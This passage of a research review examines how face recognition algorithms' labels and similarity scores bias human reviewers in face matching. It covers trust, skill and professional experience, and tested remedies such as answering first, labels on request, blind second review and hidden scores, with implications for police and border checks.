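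Neither Barragan and colleagues nor Hua and colleagues used pairs that a good algorithm gets wrong. Hua and colleagues made their wrong labels by reversing correct ones, and none of Barragan and colleagues' pairs would have caused an error in a modern commercial system. The false matches that Edakoth and colleagues collected were actual algorithm errors.

Each of their 801 reviewers judged 12 pairs without labels. Nine were pairs of different people that one commercial algorithm had falsely matched, three from each of three threshold levels, and the other three were same-person pairs. In the table, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 lets through one different-person pair in 1,000.

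| False matches that pass a threshold of | Wrongly accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, but not 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000, but not 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000, but not 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Most of the change comes at the strictest level, where reviewers wrongly accepted twice as many pairs as in the middle group. The pairs at this level were also harder than those that people had helped to select for a standard test, the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, on which d′ is between 1.64 and 1.75.

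A strict system's rare wrong "same" labels therefore fall on the pairs that people find hardest.

A stricter threshold still leaves far fewer false matches in total, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of those that reach the screen. In a million comparisons of different people, a threshold set to a false match rate of one in 1,000 lets through about 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would accept about 90 of them. A threshold set to one in 100,000 lets through about ten, and reviewers would accept about two.

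How well people catch false matches also depends on the algorithm. At the strictest level, d′ ranged from 1.06 for one algorithm's false matches to 1.44 for another's. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people can catch them.

A "same" label would probably lead reviewers to accept more of these pairs. The experiment had no labels, so this is an inference, but the researchers note that information from the algorithm could make reviewers less likely to catch its false matches. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, a "same" label lowered the criterion by 0.11 compared with no label. The same shift here would raise wrong acceptances at the strictest level from 21% to about 25%. A shift of about 0.23, half the gap that Barragan and colleagues found for masked faces in their first study, would raise them to about 28%.

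These figures could be too low for a real checkpoint or police search. Three-quarters of the pairs each reviewer saw showed different people, which may have made reviewers more inclined to answer "different". At a border, nearly every pair is a true match, so officers may be more inclined to answer "same". The photographs were also all high quality, front-facing and evenly lit. A police database can hold far more people than the roughly 2,100 in this study, so a search is more likely to turn up an extremely close lookalike. But trained examiners would probably catch more of these false matches than the untrained volunteers did.

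## Which reviewers follow the algorithm most

People differ widely in how well they match faces, and they may differ as much in how strongly an algorithm's label influences them. Studies of individual traits usually report the overall gain in accuracy, which depends mostly on correct labels because an accurate system gives few wrong ones. People with a trait linked to large gains may therefore also be easier to mislead, which researchers can check only on trials where the label is wrong.

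### Trust in the system

The fullest evidence on trust comes from Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. They first analysed data from 101 people who had seen labels from the 97.6% accurate system in Carragher and Hancock's earlier experiments. After the task, these people said whether they thought they were better than a computer at matching faces, and whether they would choose help from a computer or a person next time. Those who favoured the computer had gained more from the labels.

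None of these questions asked about trust directly, and participants answered them after using the labels, so the people the system helped most may have come to like it for that reason. The researchers therefore preregistered a new experiment that measured trust beforehand. In it, 160 Americans judged 40 pairs of faces from a standard face matching test without labels and another 40 with them. The simulated system was right on 38 of the 40 labeled pairs, and participants knew it was 95% accurate.

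Between the two parts, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the system to judge pairs accurately and how confident they were in their own ability. Their "relative trust" was the trust rating minus the confidence rating. They also said whether they trusted the system to help them (yes or no) and answered the two earlier questions again.

Good matchers have fewer mistakes to correct, so the researchers expressed most gains as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who made 14 mistakes alone and 7 with labels had a gain of 50%. The table shows the mean gain in the earlier data and the median gain in the new experiment.

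| Belief | Earlier data, gain in accuracy | New experiment, share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| The system is better at this than I am | 10.2 points | 60% |
| I am better at this than the system | 6.6 points | 22% |
| I would rather work with the system | 12.9 points | 58% |
| I would rather work with a person | 5.6 points | 40% |

People who said they trusted the system also gained more accuracy with its help. The median gain was 10 percentage points among the 130 who said they trusted it and 6.25 among the other 30 (p = 0.027). The two groups' unaided accuracy did not differ significantly. Gains tended to be larger among people with higher relative trust (correlation 0.32).

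Each person judged two of the error pairs without a label and two others with a wrong label, and the researchers swapped the sets between participants. Without labels, people who trusted the system and people who did not were both right on about 78% of these pairs. With wrong labels, accuracy fell to 53% among those who trusted the system and 66.5% among those who did not (p = 0.044). People with more trust therefore appear to benefit more from correct labels and to be misled more by wrong ones.

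The two effects differed greatly in size because nearly all the labels were correct. The trusting group gained 3.75 points more than the others, or 1.5 pairs out of 40, even though wrong labels led them to misjudge about a quarter of a pair more. By this rough count, trusting the labels would stop helping only if about a quarter of them were wrong.

The evidence for the extra harm is much weaker than the evidence for the extra gain. The researchers did not plan the comparison on wrongly labelled pairs in advance, and the 30 distrustful people gave only 60 answers on those pairs. If about eight of those answers had been different, the gap between the groups would have disappeared.

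After the task, Mueller and colleagues asked the 56 participants who saw labels ten questions about trust in AI, adapted from a survey about police use of AI. Trust scores had almost no correlation with the share of possible gain that participants achieved (−0.04) or with their accuracy when they had labels (−0.08).

The two studies' results on gains conflict less than they seem to. With only 56 people, a measured correlation of −0.04 is compatible with a true one of up to about 0.2. In Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's experiment, the plain trust rating correlated only 0.18 with gains, and the correlation reached 0.32 only when they subtracted self-confidence. A person's general attitude to AI may be a poor guide to whether they will believe a particular system over their own judgment. The results for accuracy with labels are harder to reconcile, because trust correlated 0.25 with that accuracy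 in the larger study.

Trust is also not very stable. Of the 30 people who distrusted the system at first, 14 said afterwards that it had helped them. About half of the people in the 2021 data would choose the system over a human partner, compared with 79% in the experiment from early 2023. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock suggest that the example labels shown before the newer task may have impressed people, or that attitudes to AI had changed.

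Describing the reviewer's job differently seems to have little effect on trust. *The Effect of Perceived Task Role on Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, reports an experiment in which some students were told to oversee a system's decisions and others to use the system as an assistant. Both groups had the same labels and task. They did not differ significantly in trust or accuracy, but with 73 students instead of the planned 126, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

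### Confidence in oneself

In Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's experiment, people who were more confident in their own matching gained slightly less from labels (a correlation of −0.17). Confidence did not correlate significantly with how accurate people were alone, and those who thought they could beat the system were not significantly better matchers than those who thought they could not.

Overconfidence does not explain why the average person overturned correct labels, though. After the unaided part, participants estimated they had got 64% of the pairs right, when they had got 82% right. They then predicted they would get 81.5% right with help from a system they knew was 95% accurate. Of the 160 participants, 12 expected to do better than the system and 127 expected to do worse. Many people apparently expected to overrule correct labels even though they rated the system's ability well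 above their own.

These results concern only overall gains. The researchers compared answers on the error pairs by trust but not by self-confidence, so it is unclear whether confident people are better at resisting wrong labels. Hua and colleagues linked switching to confidence in a single answer, which changes from pair to pair and is not a trait.

### Face-matching ability

Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect better face matchers to follow the algorithm less, since a label should shift the criterion less in a reviewer with a higher d′.

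The best evidence that some reviewers use labels well comes from the skilled subgroup in Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's experiment. Of the 160 participants, 37 did better than the system, and 15 of those got every pair right. Another 37 equalled the system's 95% accuracy, but only eight did so by copying every label. Another eight corrected both of the system's errors but overturned two correct labels, and the other 21 must have corrected one error and overturned one correct label.

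Luck probably accounts for some of these results. If all 160 people had had the same chance of catching a wrong label and the same chance of overturning a correct one, about 18 would have beaten the system by chance. In fact 37 did, which suggests that people differ in how well they use labels, but many of the 37 might not do so again. For example, three people with perfect unaided scores made one, two and three mistakes when they had labels.

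The 74 people who equalled or beat the system had averaged 85.7% when working alone, compared with 79.2% for everyone else. Within this group, those who beat the system by scoring 100% with labels had done about as well alone (86.2%) as those who equalled it by scoring 95% (85.1%). Since trust also correlated with accuracy in the labelled part, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock concluded that the best users of the system were skilled matchers who also trusted it. Both qualities would matter because skilled people who distrust the system overturn its correct labels, while unskilled people who trust it miss its errors. The test was easier than the researchers had intended, so fewer people might beat a system on harder pairs.

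Studies disagree about whether good matchers gain more from correct labels. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, participants who were more accurate without labels achieved a larger share of their possible gain (a correlation of 0.37). In Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's experiment, they achieved a smaller share (−0.24). The difference may arise because Mueller and colleagues' participants judged each pair twice in a row, while Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's saw different pairs with and without labels. With different pairs, someone who was lucky on the unaided ones would seem to gain little from the labels, or even to lose. Neither correlation shows whether skill protects against wrong labels, and Mueller and colleagues' algorithm never gave any.

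Curley and colleagues ran an experiment using statements from a supposed "super-recogniser" (a person, not an algorithm). They also tested whether strong face recognition ability protects people from bias. Participants took the Cambridge Face Memory Test, a standard measure of how well people learn and recognise new faces.

Participants were right about 83% of the time when the statement was correct and 76% when it was wrong. Memory test scores did not predict accuracy, and high scorers did not do significantly better in any condition with a statement. Curley and colleagues concluded that superior ability does not weaken the bias.

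The data are weak evidence for that conclusion. Only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about exceptional ability. The scores also did not correlate with overall accuracy, so the test may not have measured the skill this task required, which Curley and colleagues consider the most likely explanation. Their statistical model adjusted for test scores but did not test whether the statements had less effect on people with higher scores.

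### Professional experience

Facial examiners make slow, detailed comparisons, often as evidence for an investigation or a trial. Facial reviewers, such as staff who check passport applications, make many quick decisions. Examiners are usually much better than the public at matching faces, but many reviewers are not, and years in the job do not reliably improve their accuracy.

Few researchers have tested such professionals with an algorithm's labels. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Optimizing face-matching with artificial intelligence (AI) through trust calibration*, Ng (2024) compared 28 professionals with 28 novices of similar age and the same gender balance. The professionals included 17 facial examiners, three facial reviewers and two police investigators.

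Each person judged 40 pairs of faces and rated their confidence. They then saw a "same" or "different" label, rated their trust in it from 0 to 100 and answered again. The labels were wrong on half of the pairs, and participants knew only that the system's reliability was unknown. Each pair appeared with a correct label for some people and a wrong one for others.

| | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
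| Accuracy with a correct label | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy with a wrong label | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| Difference | 23.6 points | 19.3 points |
| Trust in correct labels | 55 | 72 |
| Trust in wrong labels | 35 | 52 |

The professionals were significantly better than the novices when the label was correct (p = 0.002) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.196). Wrong labels removed much of their advantage. The professionals also trusted the labels less than the novices did, but their answers depended on the labels at least as much.

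The criterion, c, shows the same pattern. As with Fysh's figures, the gap between the criteria for "same" and "different" labels is half the difference in d′ between correctly and wrongly labelled pairs. Professionals had a d′ of 2.93 with correct labels and 1.21 with wrong ones, so their criterion gap was 0.86. Novices had 2.23 and 0.99, so theirs was 0.62. If both groups had given the labels equal weight, the professionals' gap should have been smaller, because they were better at telling the faces apart.

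These gaps are approximate because they come from averages of individual scores on 20 pairs of each kind. They also combine the help from correct labels with the harm from wrong ones, so they do not prove that wrong labels misled the professionals more than the novices. However, they give no sign that professional experience protected anyone.

It is also unclear whether professionals switch answers less often than novices. Ng writes in one place that professionals were less likely to change their answers after seeing the label, and in another that expertise did not significantly predict changes. The two groups differed by less than one percentage point in how often they changed to a wrong answer. Professionals did so on 8.8% of different-person pairs and 14.8% of same-person pairs, and novices on 9.4% and 15.5%.

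Studies of candidate lists also suggest that experience gives limited protection. Ng describes an experiment by Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) in which longer lists led both experienced and inexperienced facial reviewers to make more false matches. Fingerprint examiners were more likely to falsely match a print near the top of a list.

Seventeen examiners are too few to show how this profession responds to labels, and Ng did not report their results separately from the other professionals' results. Using a system may also change how people respond to its labels. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock found that trust rose slightly during a single session, from 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and suggested that professionals who use such systems regularly may trust them more than the public does.

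### Age, sex and race

There is no good evidence that age, sex or race makes people more likely to follow a label. Howard and colleagues found similar shifts across all three, but few other researchers have looked. Edakoth and colleagues recorded all three only to check that their sample was balanced, and their reviewers saw no labels. Some other samples had too little racial variety to compare groups. In Ng's experiment, 55 of the 56 participants were white, as were all 86 people in one of Kokje and colleagues' experiments.

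People find faces of another race harder to match, so the same reviewer might follow labels more when the traveller or suspect is of another race. Testing this would require reviewers and faces of several races, with the same rate of wrong labels for each combination of reviewer race and face race.

### Too few errors to measure a person

Even with the right participants, it is difficult to measure one person's susceptibility because a realistic system produces few error trials. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's participants each saw two wrong labels. Kokje and colleagues' participants saw three in each block of 40 pairs, and the researchers thought their analysis of wrong labels might have lacked the power to detect a difference.

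Suppose one reviewer accepts 20% of wrong labels and another accepts 40%. If each sees two wrong labels, the second will accept more of them only 46% of the time. They will tie 39% of the time, and the first will accept more the remaining 15%. To rank the two correctly 95% of the time, an experimenter would have to show each of them about 30 wrong labels. If the system is right 95% of the time, each reviewer would have to judge about 600 pairs to see that many.

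This noise also weakens any correlation between a trait and the acceptance of wrong labels, so a study could easily miss a real link. Comparing large groups avoids part of the problem, because the error trials add up across people. But a group difference does not show which job applicants would be easy to mislead.

Showing reviewers more wrong labels makes it easier to measure how much each one follows the algorithm, but it also changes the behavior being measured. Each of Ng's participants saw 20 wrong labels, enough for a rough individual score, but only because the system was wrong half of the time. Someone who resists such an unreliable system may still accept a rare error from one that has been right all day.

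## Attempts to reduce the bias

Remedies can change reviewers' instructions, what the screen shows, when it shows it, or to whom. A remedy that makes reviewers doubt the algorithm's wrong answers may also make them reject right ones, so a useful test has to count both effects. In face matching, researchers have run such tests on warnings, scores beside a label, and labels that appear late or only on request. Shuffled candidate lists, blind second reviews and lists containing known-innocent faces are still only recommendations, mostly borrowed from fingerprint work and police line-ups.

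### Instructions and notices

Telling reviewers to disregard the algorithm does not work well. Student participants in Fysh and Bindemann's study followed labels they had been told to ignore. *Verifying unfamiliar identities* reports a similar effect with names. People compared two names before comparing two faces, as a clerk checking identity documents might. Matching names made them more likely to answer "same", even after the researchers told them not to rely on the names. Matching expiry dates had no such effect, so the bias seems to come from information about who a person is, which an algorithm's "same person" label also provides.

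Stating the algorithm's accuracy has not reliably helped either. A notice that the algorithm has changed shows slightly more promise. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) had 320 Europeans judge 30 pairs of faces each, 24 of which showed the same person. Most participants answered first, then saw a suggestion and a similarity score and could revise their answer. The researchers introduced errors by replacing the score s with 1 − s on chosen pairs.

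In one experiment, the system was right on about 95% of the first ten pairs, 50% of the next ten and 5% of the last ten. Some participants knew beforehand that they would work with machines A, B and C, and they saw a notice when each one took over. The notice did not indicate whether the new machine was better or worse. On pairs of moderate difficulty, accuracy fell after people saw the system's suggestions, from 71% to 67% among those who got no notice and from 70% to 69% among those who got one. The researchers concluded that people who see a system succeed early on keep relying on it as it declines, and that a simple notice can prevent this.

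The evidence that the notice helps is weak. Each group had only 20 people, the researchers reported no significance tests, and the two drops differed by just three points. On harder pairs, people changed some of their answers after the suggestions, but accuracy stayed almost the same, with or without the notice.

### Scores, layout and list order

Police officers who use face searches are sometimes told to disregard the similarity percentages. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction and different screen layouts in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. They imitated SARI, the Italian police system, which returns 50 candidates in order of similarity and leaves the decision to the officer.

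The 180 non-expert participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50. They did this for ten lists, five of which did not contain the person. They could click on any candidate to see it beside the original face, so the task mixed memory with face matching. Some saw the candidates one at a time, some four at a time, and some in a larger grid. Within each layout, a third of participants saw no percentages, a third saw them, and a third saw them but were told to ignore them.

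Lists without the right person are much like error trials, because every candidate is wrong, including the one with the highest percentage. The table shows how often people picked someone from these lists.

| Layout | No percentages | Percentages | Percentages, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four at a time | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

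Neither the percentages nor the instruction had a significant overall effect on these false picks (p = 0.26), but the layout did. People who saw the grid made false picks on 28% of the lists, compared with 41% for four at a time (p = 0.040) and 40% for one at a time (p = 0.076). Naser and colleagues therefore recommend the grid.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend the opposite, showing candidates one at a time, based on research showing that eyewitnesses tend to pick the closest likeness when they see a whole line-up at once. They also suggest hiding the scores, and the table gives some support to that combination. Without percentages, people who saw one face at a time made fewer false picks than people who saw the grid. The grid did better only in the groups that saw percentages. This pattern could be chance, since each cell had 20 people and the test for it was not significant (p = 0.08).

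In the one-at-a-time layout, people told to ignore the percentages opened about 47 side-by-side comparisons over the session, against about 27 in the other two groups, but they were no more accurate. Naser and colleagues suggest that trying to ignore a visible number takes effort that could go into looking at the faces.

Their experiment tested hiding the score but apparently not shuffling the list, since the software had ranked the candidates by similarity. Shuffling removes the cue that led fingerprint examiners to favour the top of the list. It also removes useful information, because the right person, if present, is usually near the top, so reviewers would have to look at every face equally carefully. Gibb and Riemen, whose fingerprint service is considering both hiding scores and shuffling lists, say more research is needed on how these changes would affect examiners.

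Stewart and Kukucka also propose adding faces to the candidate list of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. In an ordinary search, every candidate is a possible suspect, so nobody can tell at the time whether a pick is right. A reviewer who picks a known-innocent face has certainly made a mistake, and counting these mistakes would show how often each reviewer picks someone merely because they look similar. But the added faces would lengthen the list, and longer lists lead to more false matches.

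### Explanations of the algorithm's answer

A score shows how alike two faces are to the algorithm, but not why. Researchers have developed explanations for these scores, most often saliency maps, which colour the parts of the photographs that affected the score most. In *Found in Translation* (2025), Doh, Rodrigues and colleagues made such maps by hiding one region at a time, such as the nose, in both photographs and recalculating the score. If the score falls, the hidden region had been raising it. Their maps show similar regions in orange and dissimilar ones in purple, and a small language model turns the results into a short written explanation.

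One example map compares two different people whose faces received a similarity score of 0.47. Their noses and lower lips differ, but the algorithm treated the upper halves of their faces as alike, which explains the fairly high score. A reviewer who saw this map might check the nose and mouth more carefully.

A saliency map could also make a wrong label more convincing. According to *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024), a map for a declared match should show which regions the model treated as similar. On a false match, those regions caused the mistake, and they probably look alike to the reviewer too. The maps can also leave out important evidence. The method in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) cannot show similarities that extend over the whole face, such as its shape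 or skin colour.

Only a test that includes trials where the algorithm is wrong could show whether maps make reviewers more careful or more trusting, and face matching researchers have hardly begun such tests. Doh and colleagues checked whether their maps reflected the algorithm's behaviour, then asked people recruited through Instagram, Reddit and university mailing lists which explanations they found clear and useful, but did not measure whether the maps improved decisions. The 2022 design study listed helping people with hard pairs as future work.

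The closest experiment with faces involved a different task. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues had 1,560 people judge whether faces were real or computer-generated, with help from an AI system. According to Kokje and colleagues, seeing the system's decision improved people's performance, but seeing saliency maps did not.

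Studies in other fields have found that explanations can improve decisions, make no difference, or lead people to accept more wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people relied more on wrong recommendations when the explanations included examples of similar cases, although the examples seemed to make the system's predictions easier to interpret.

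### Answering before seeing the label

Reviewers who answer before seeing the algorithm's label can't use it as a starting point. But a label that always appears afterwards can still lead them to give up correct answers, as participants in Hua and colleagues' study often did.

Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also had people answer first, and some of their groups worked with a system whose accuracy stayed constant. The table gives these groups' accuracy before and after they saw its suggestions.

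| System's accuracy | Moderate pairs, before → after | Hard pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% → 80% | 58% → 65% |
| 50% | 69% → 66% | 55% → 56% |
| 5% | 64% → 61% | 54% → 38% |

A system that is wrong 95% of the time is unrealistic, but it gave each person 28 or 29 trials with a wrong suggestion. On moderate pairs, the wrong suggestions lowered people's accuracy by only three percentage points. On hard pairs they lowered it by 16, a net loss of about three in ten of the correct first answers. Afterwards, people who had judged the hard pairs rated accurate and inaccurate systems as about equally useful. Answering first therefore seems to protect people mainly on pairs they can already judge fairly well. Groups of 20 people are too small to show exactly how much.

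### Labels and scores on request

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues tested three ways of delaying the algorithm's output while leaving the photographs on the screen. They preregistered all three experiments and recruited people living in Germany. The algorithm, FaceNet, was wrong on three of every 40 pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong but not how often, and the best-performing 10% earned a bonus.

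In Experiment 1a, 80 people judged 160 pairs. On half of the pairs, the label appeared with the faces. On the other half, people could press a key to see it before answering, and they did so on 26.5% of those pairs. Giving people this choice did not significantly change overall accuracy (p = 0.255).

It did change which mistakes people made. Converting the model's published odds gives these estimates for a typical person and a typical pair:

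| | Label always shown | Label available, not requested | Label requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Algorithm wrong | 69% | 81% | 62% |

On pairs the algorithm got wrong, people were most accurate when they chose not to see its answer and least accurate when they asked for it, though not significantly less accurate than when the label was always shown. On pairs it got right, they were slightly less accurate without seeing its answer. These pairs were far more common, so the small loss on them offset the larger gain on the algorithm's errors.

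People chose when to request a label, and the statistical model can only partly correct for this, so the last two columns do not isolate the effect of requesting one. The comparison between the two halves of the experiment is more reliable, because the researchers decided which pairs had labels on request. In the model that compares only these halves, estimated accuracy when the algorithm was wrong was about 77% with labels on request and 70% with labels always shown, but this difference was not statistically significant.

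In Experiment 1b, 77 people always saw the label, and on half of the pairs they had to press a key to see the similarity percentage too. The instructions explained that the percentage measured how alike the faces were and that anything above 60% counted as a match, so these people could probably interpret the numbers, unlike the participants who saw percentages in the team's study of design factors.

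People asked for the percentage on only 12.6% of pairs. They asked more often when the label was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%), so they may have had some sense of which labels were doubtful. But showing the percentage only on request, instead of always, made no significant difference to accuracy. When the label was right, people who asked for the percentage did worse than people who saw it automatically (p = 0.014).

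When the label was wrong, people who asked had the highest average accuracy, but the difference was not significant and may not be real. In the published odds, which adjust for the person and the pair, their accuracy was slightly lower than that of people who always saw the percentage.

People followed requested labels more, but agreed with the algorithm less after requesting a score. Kokje and colleagues think this may be because people ask for labels when they cannot decide and for scores when they already doubt the label. Undecided people then tend to accept the label, while a score does little to remove doubt, even when the label is right.

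### Labels only on disagreement

Participants in Experiment 2 did not have this choice. Eighty-six people judged 120 face pairs in three blocks of 40. One block had no labels, and another had a label beside every pair. In the third, people answered first, saw the label only if it contradicted them, and could then change their answer. They knew that a contradiction did not necessarily mean they were wrong.

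Average accuracy in this block was 93.17%, slightly above the algorithm's 92.5%. This was the only condition in the three experiments in which people were more accurate on average than the algorithm. They were significantly more accurate than without labels, but not significantly more accurate than with a label beside every pair.

Showing labels only when there was disagreement also seemed to reduce both kinds of mistake. Underreliance (rejecting a correct label) fell from 5.58% to 4.01% of all decisions, and overreliance (accepting a wrong one) fell from 2.12% to 0.9%.

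The second figure leaves out some mistakes. In another 1.92% of decisions, the person's first answer already agreed with the wrong algorithm. No label appeared, so these decisions did not count as accepting advice, but the final answer was still wrong and nothing had prompted the person to look again. Including them, wrong answers that agreed with the algorithm made up 0.9% + 1.92% = 2.82% of decisions, more than the 2.12% when labels were always shown.

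The algorithm was wrong on only 7.5% of pairs, so these small percentages hide a large effect on error trials:

2.12 / 7.5 ≈ 28% wrong with labels always shown

2.82 / 7.5 ≈ 38% wrong with labels only on disagreement

The published percentages also make it possible to recover the number of decisions of each kind.

| Wrong final answers | Label always shown | Label only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
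| Algorithm wrong (258 decisions), label seen | 73 | 31 |
| Algorithm wrong, no label appeared | 0 | 66 |
| Algorithm right (3,182 decisions) | 192 | 138 |
| All 3,440 decisions | 265 | 235 |

The design prevented 54 mistakes where the algorithm was right and added 24 where the algorithm was wrong. Overall accuracy therefore rose a little, but people became worse at catching the algorithm's errors, and catching those errors is often the reason for having a reviewer.

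It is less clear why they became worse. People gave the 66 first answers that matched the wrong algorithm before seeing a label. If about a quarter of people would misjudge the same pairs without a label, most of the 73 mistakes made with labels always shown would have happened anyway. The main harm would then come from the 31 correct answers that people changed when the label contradicted them.

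Alternatively, people may have answered less carefully at first because they expected a warning if they were wrong. In that case, the missing warning contributed to the 66 mistakes. Accuracy on these pairs in the block without labels would help decide between the two explanations, but the article gives that block's accuracy only for all pairs together. The evidence also comes from only nine different error pairs, three in each block.

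People kept a correct answer on 161 of the 192 occasions (84%) when a wrong label contradicted it, and kept an incorrect answer on 41% of the occasions when a correct label contradicted it. They were more confident when rejecting wrong labels than when making mistakes, but those who switched to a correct answer were no more confident than those who ended up wrong.

Kokje and colleagues suggest that delayed labels may suit high-risk work such as passport control, where some scepticism is desirable. The results on error trials suggest the opposite for labels shown only when the reviewer and the algorithm disagree. Reviewers need a prompt to act on their scepticism, and this design gives none when they make the same mistake as the algorithm.

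Disagreement between a person and the algorithm is still a useful sign that the algorithm may be wrong. People's first answers contradicted the algorithm on 530 of the 3,440 decisions, and the algorithm was wrong in 36% of those cases, compared with 7.5% overall. An organisation could send these pairs to another reviewer instead of asking the first one to reconsider. But even a perfect second reviewer would miss the 66 mistakes on which the first reviewer and the algorithm agreed, because those pairs would not be sent on.

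### Examining the evidence in a fixed order

Forensic scientists have a more general version of answering first, called linear sequential unmasking. Examiners study the evidence from the crime scene and record what they find before they see the material they will compare it with. In the fingerprint service that Gibb and Riemen describe, examiners analyse the mark from the crime scene before they see the candidate's print. The mark is often smudged, while the print is clear, so an examiner who sees the print first may work backwards and find features in the mark that aren't there.

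A face examiner could do the same by noting the visible features in a blurred surveillance image before seeing any candidate. The face matching experiments have not tested this step, because their participants saw both photographs at once and the algorithm's answer later.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend an expanded version of the procedure for face searches. Reviewers would never see irrelevant information, such as a candidate's criminal record. The system would hide information that is relevant but could bias them, such as the score, until they had recorded a decision. They could then change the decision but would have to document the change.

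Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that this would not necessarily prevent bias. It would make the bias visible, because anyone checking the case could see, for example, that a reviewer had rejected a candidate and then accepted the same face after seeing a score of 98. The record would also provide, from real cases, the unaided baseline that experiments need. But it would not reveal a mistake the reviewer made before seeing the score.

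### A second reviewer and independent answers

Stewart and Kukucka also recommend that a qualified colleague check every judgment without knowing the first reviewer's decision. This fits Howard and colleagues' finding that labels from a person shift answers about as much as labels from a computer. A colleague who knows the first answer will probably lean towards it, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. None of these researchers has compared blind and informed second reviewers on face matching, but Howard and colleagues cite work in which pairs who matched faces together did no better than their better member, or worse than expected if the two had made unrelated mistakes.

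Blind second reviewers can also make the same mistakes as the first, because some pairs look alike to almost everyone. At the strictest threshold that Edakoth and colleagues tested, reviewers who saw no labels accepted 21% of false matches. If two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated, both would accept about 4% (0.21²). If instead half of the pairs fooled 40% of people and the other half fooled 2%, the average would still be 21%, but both reviewers would accept about 8%.

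Requiring two reviewers to agree can also increase false rejections. Howard and colleagues' volunteers accepted 70% of same-person pairs when they saw no labels. If two such people had to accept a pair independently, as few as 49% of genuine matches would pass.

Averaging independent ratings avoids this strict rule. Phillips and colleagues averaged ratings by people and algorithms from two existing face tests. The table gives the average area under the curve (AUC) for different ways of combining the ratings.

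| Who decides | 84 pairs, 73 people | 20 pairs, 184 people |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Two people paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people paired for the best results | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| Each person averaged with the algorithm | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only sufficiently accurate people averaged with the algorithm | 0.969 | 0.975 |

Averaging with a much less accurate partner often reduced accuracy, whether the pair was two people or a person and an algorithm. For the last row, the researchers therefore averaged a person's ratings with the algorithm's only if their accuracies were close enough, and otherwise used the algorithm's answer alone.

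These figures are probably somewhat too favourable, because Phillips and colleagues chose the best pairs of people, and the cut-off for "close enough", using the same answers they then scored. An organisation would have to test its reviewers beforehand, and their accuracy might not carry over to real cases. The AUC covers all the face pairs together, so it does not show how often the combination corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

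An organisation could instead have people judge only the pairs on which the algorithm is least certain. *Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (2023) reports a test of this approach with three algorithms and four sets of about 6,000 pairs. In the best case, people decided 31% of the pairs and accuracy rose by 2.35 percentage points, or about 141 more correct answers. Accuracy rose by less than half a point in ten of the 12 combinations of algorithm and set, including one in which people decided 187 pairs and accuracy did not change.

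## What the experiments imply for police and border checks

Most people in the face matching experiments were volunteers who compared one pair of clear photographs at a time, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Police and border staff work under different conditions, most of which affect how much the algorithm's answer influences their judgment.

### The laboratory and the job

| | Most experiments | Police and border work | Probable effect on the bias |
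|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Volunteers | Staff, some of them trained | Little change |
| Photographs | Clear portraits | Often surveillance stills in police work | Stronger |
| Task | One labelled pair | A pair at a gate, a ranked list in a police search | Weaker at the list, stronger once one name leaves it |
| Stakes | A small bonus or nothing | An arrest, or an impostor let in | Unknown |
| Wrong answers | 2% to 50% of labels | Rare among all travellers, common among the cases staff check | Differs between gates and searches |

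Training probably does little to reduce the bias, since the professionals in Ng's small experiment relied on the labels at least as much as the novices did.

Poor photographs probably strengthen the bias. Masks did so in Barragan and colleagues' first study, though hardly at all in their second. Poor photographs also cause the algorithm to make more errors. According to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), low resolution, measured by the number of pixels between the pupils, can significantly degrade even the best systems. Few researchers have studied how low resolution affects human face matching.

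A candidate list gives an examiner no single answer to copy, and Stewart and Kukucka's participants did not favour the candidate with the top score. But the list does not go much further than the examiner. When the examiner picks one face and sends the name to a detective, the detective receives something very like a "same person" label, from a colleague as well as a computer.

The experiments provide almost no evidence on how the stakes of a real decision affect judgment. Kokje and colleagues paid a bonus to their best participants, who still accepted many wrong labels, but a bonus is a poor substitute for the consequences of an arrest. Fear of jailing an innocent person could make an officer stricter about declaring a match, while fear of letting a dangerous person go could make the officer less strict.

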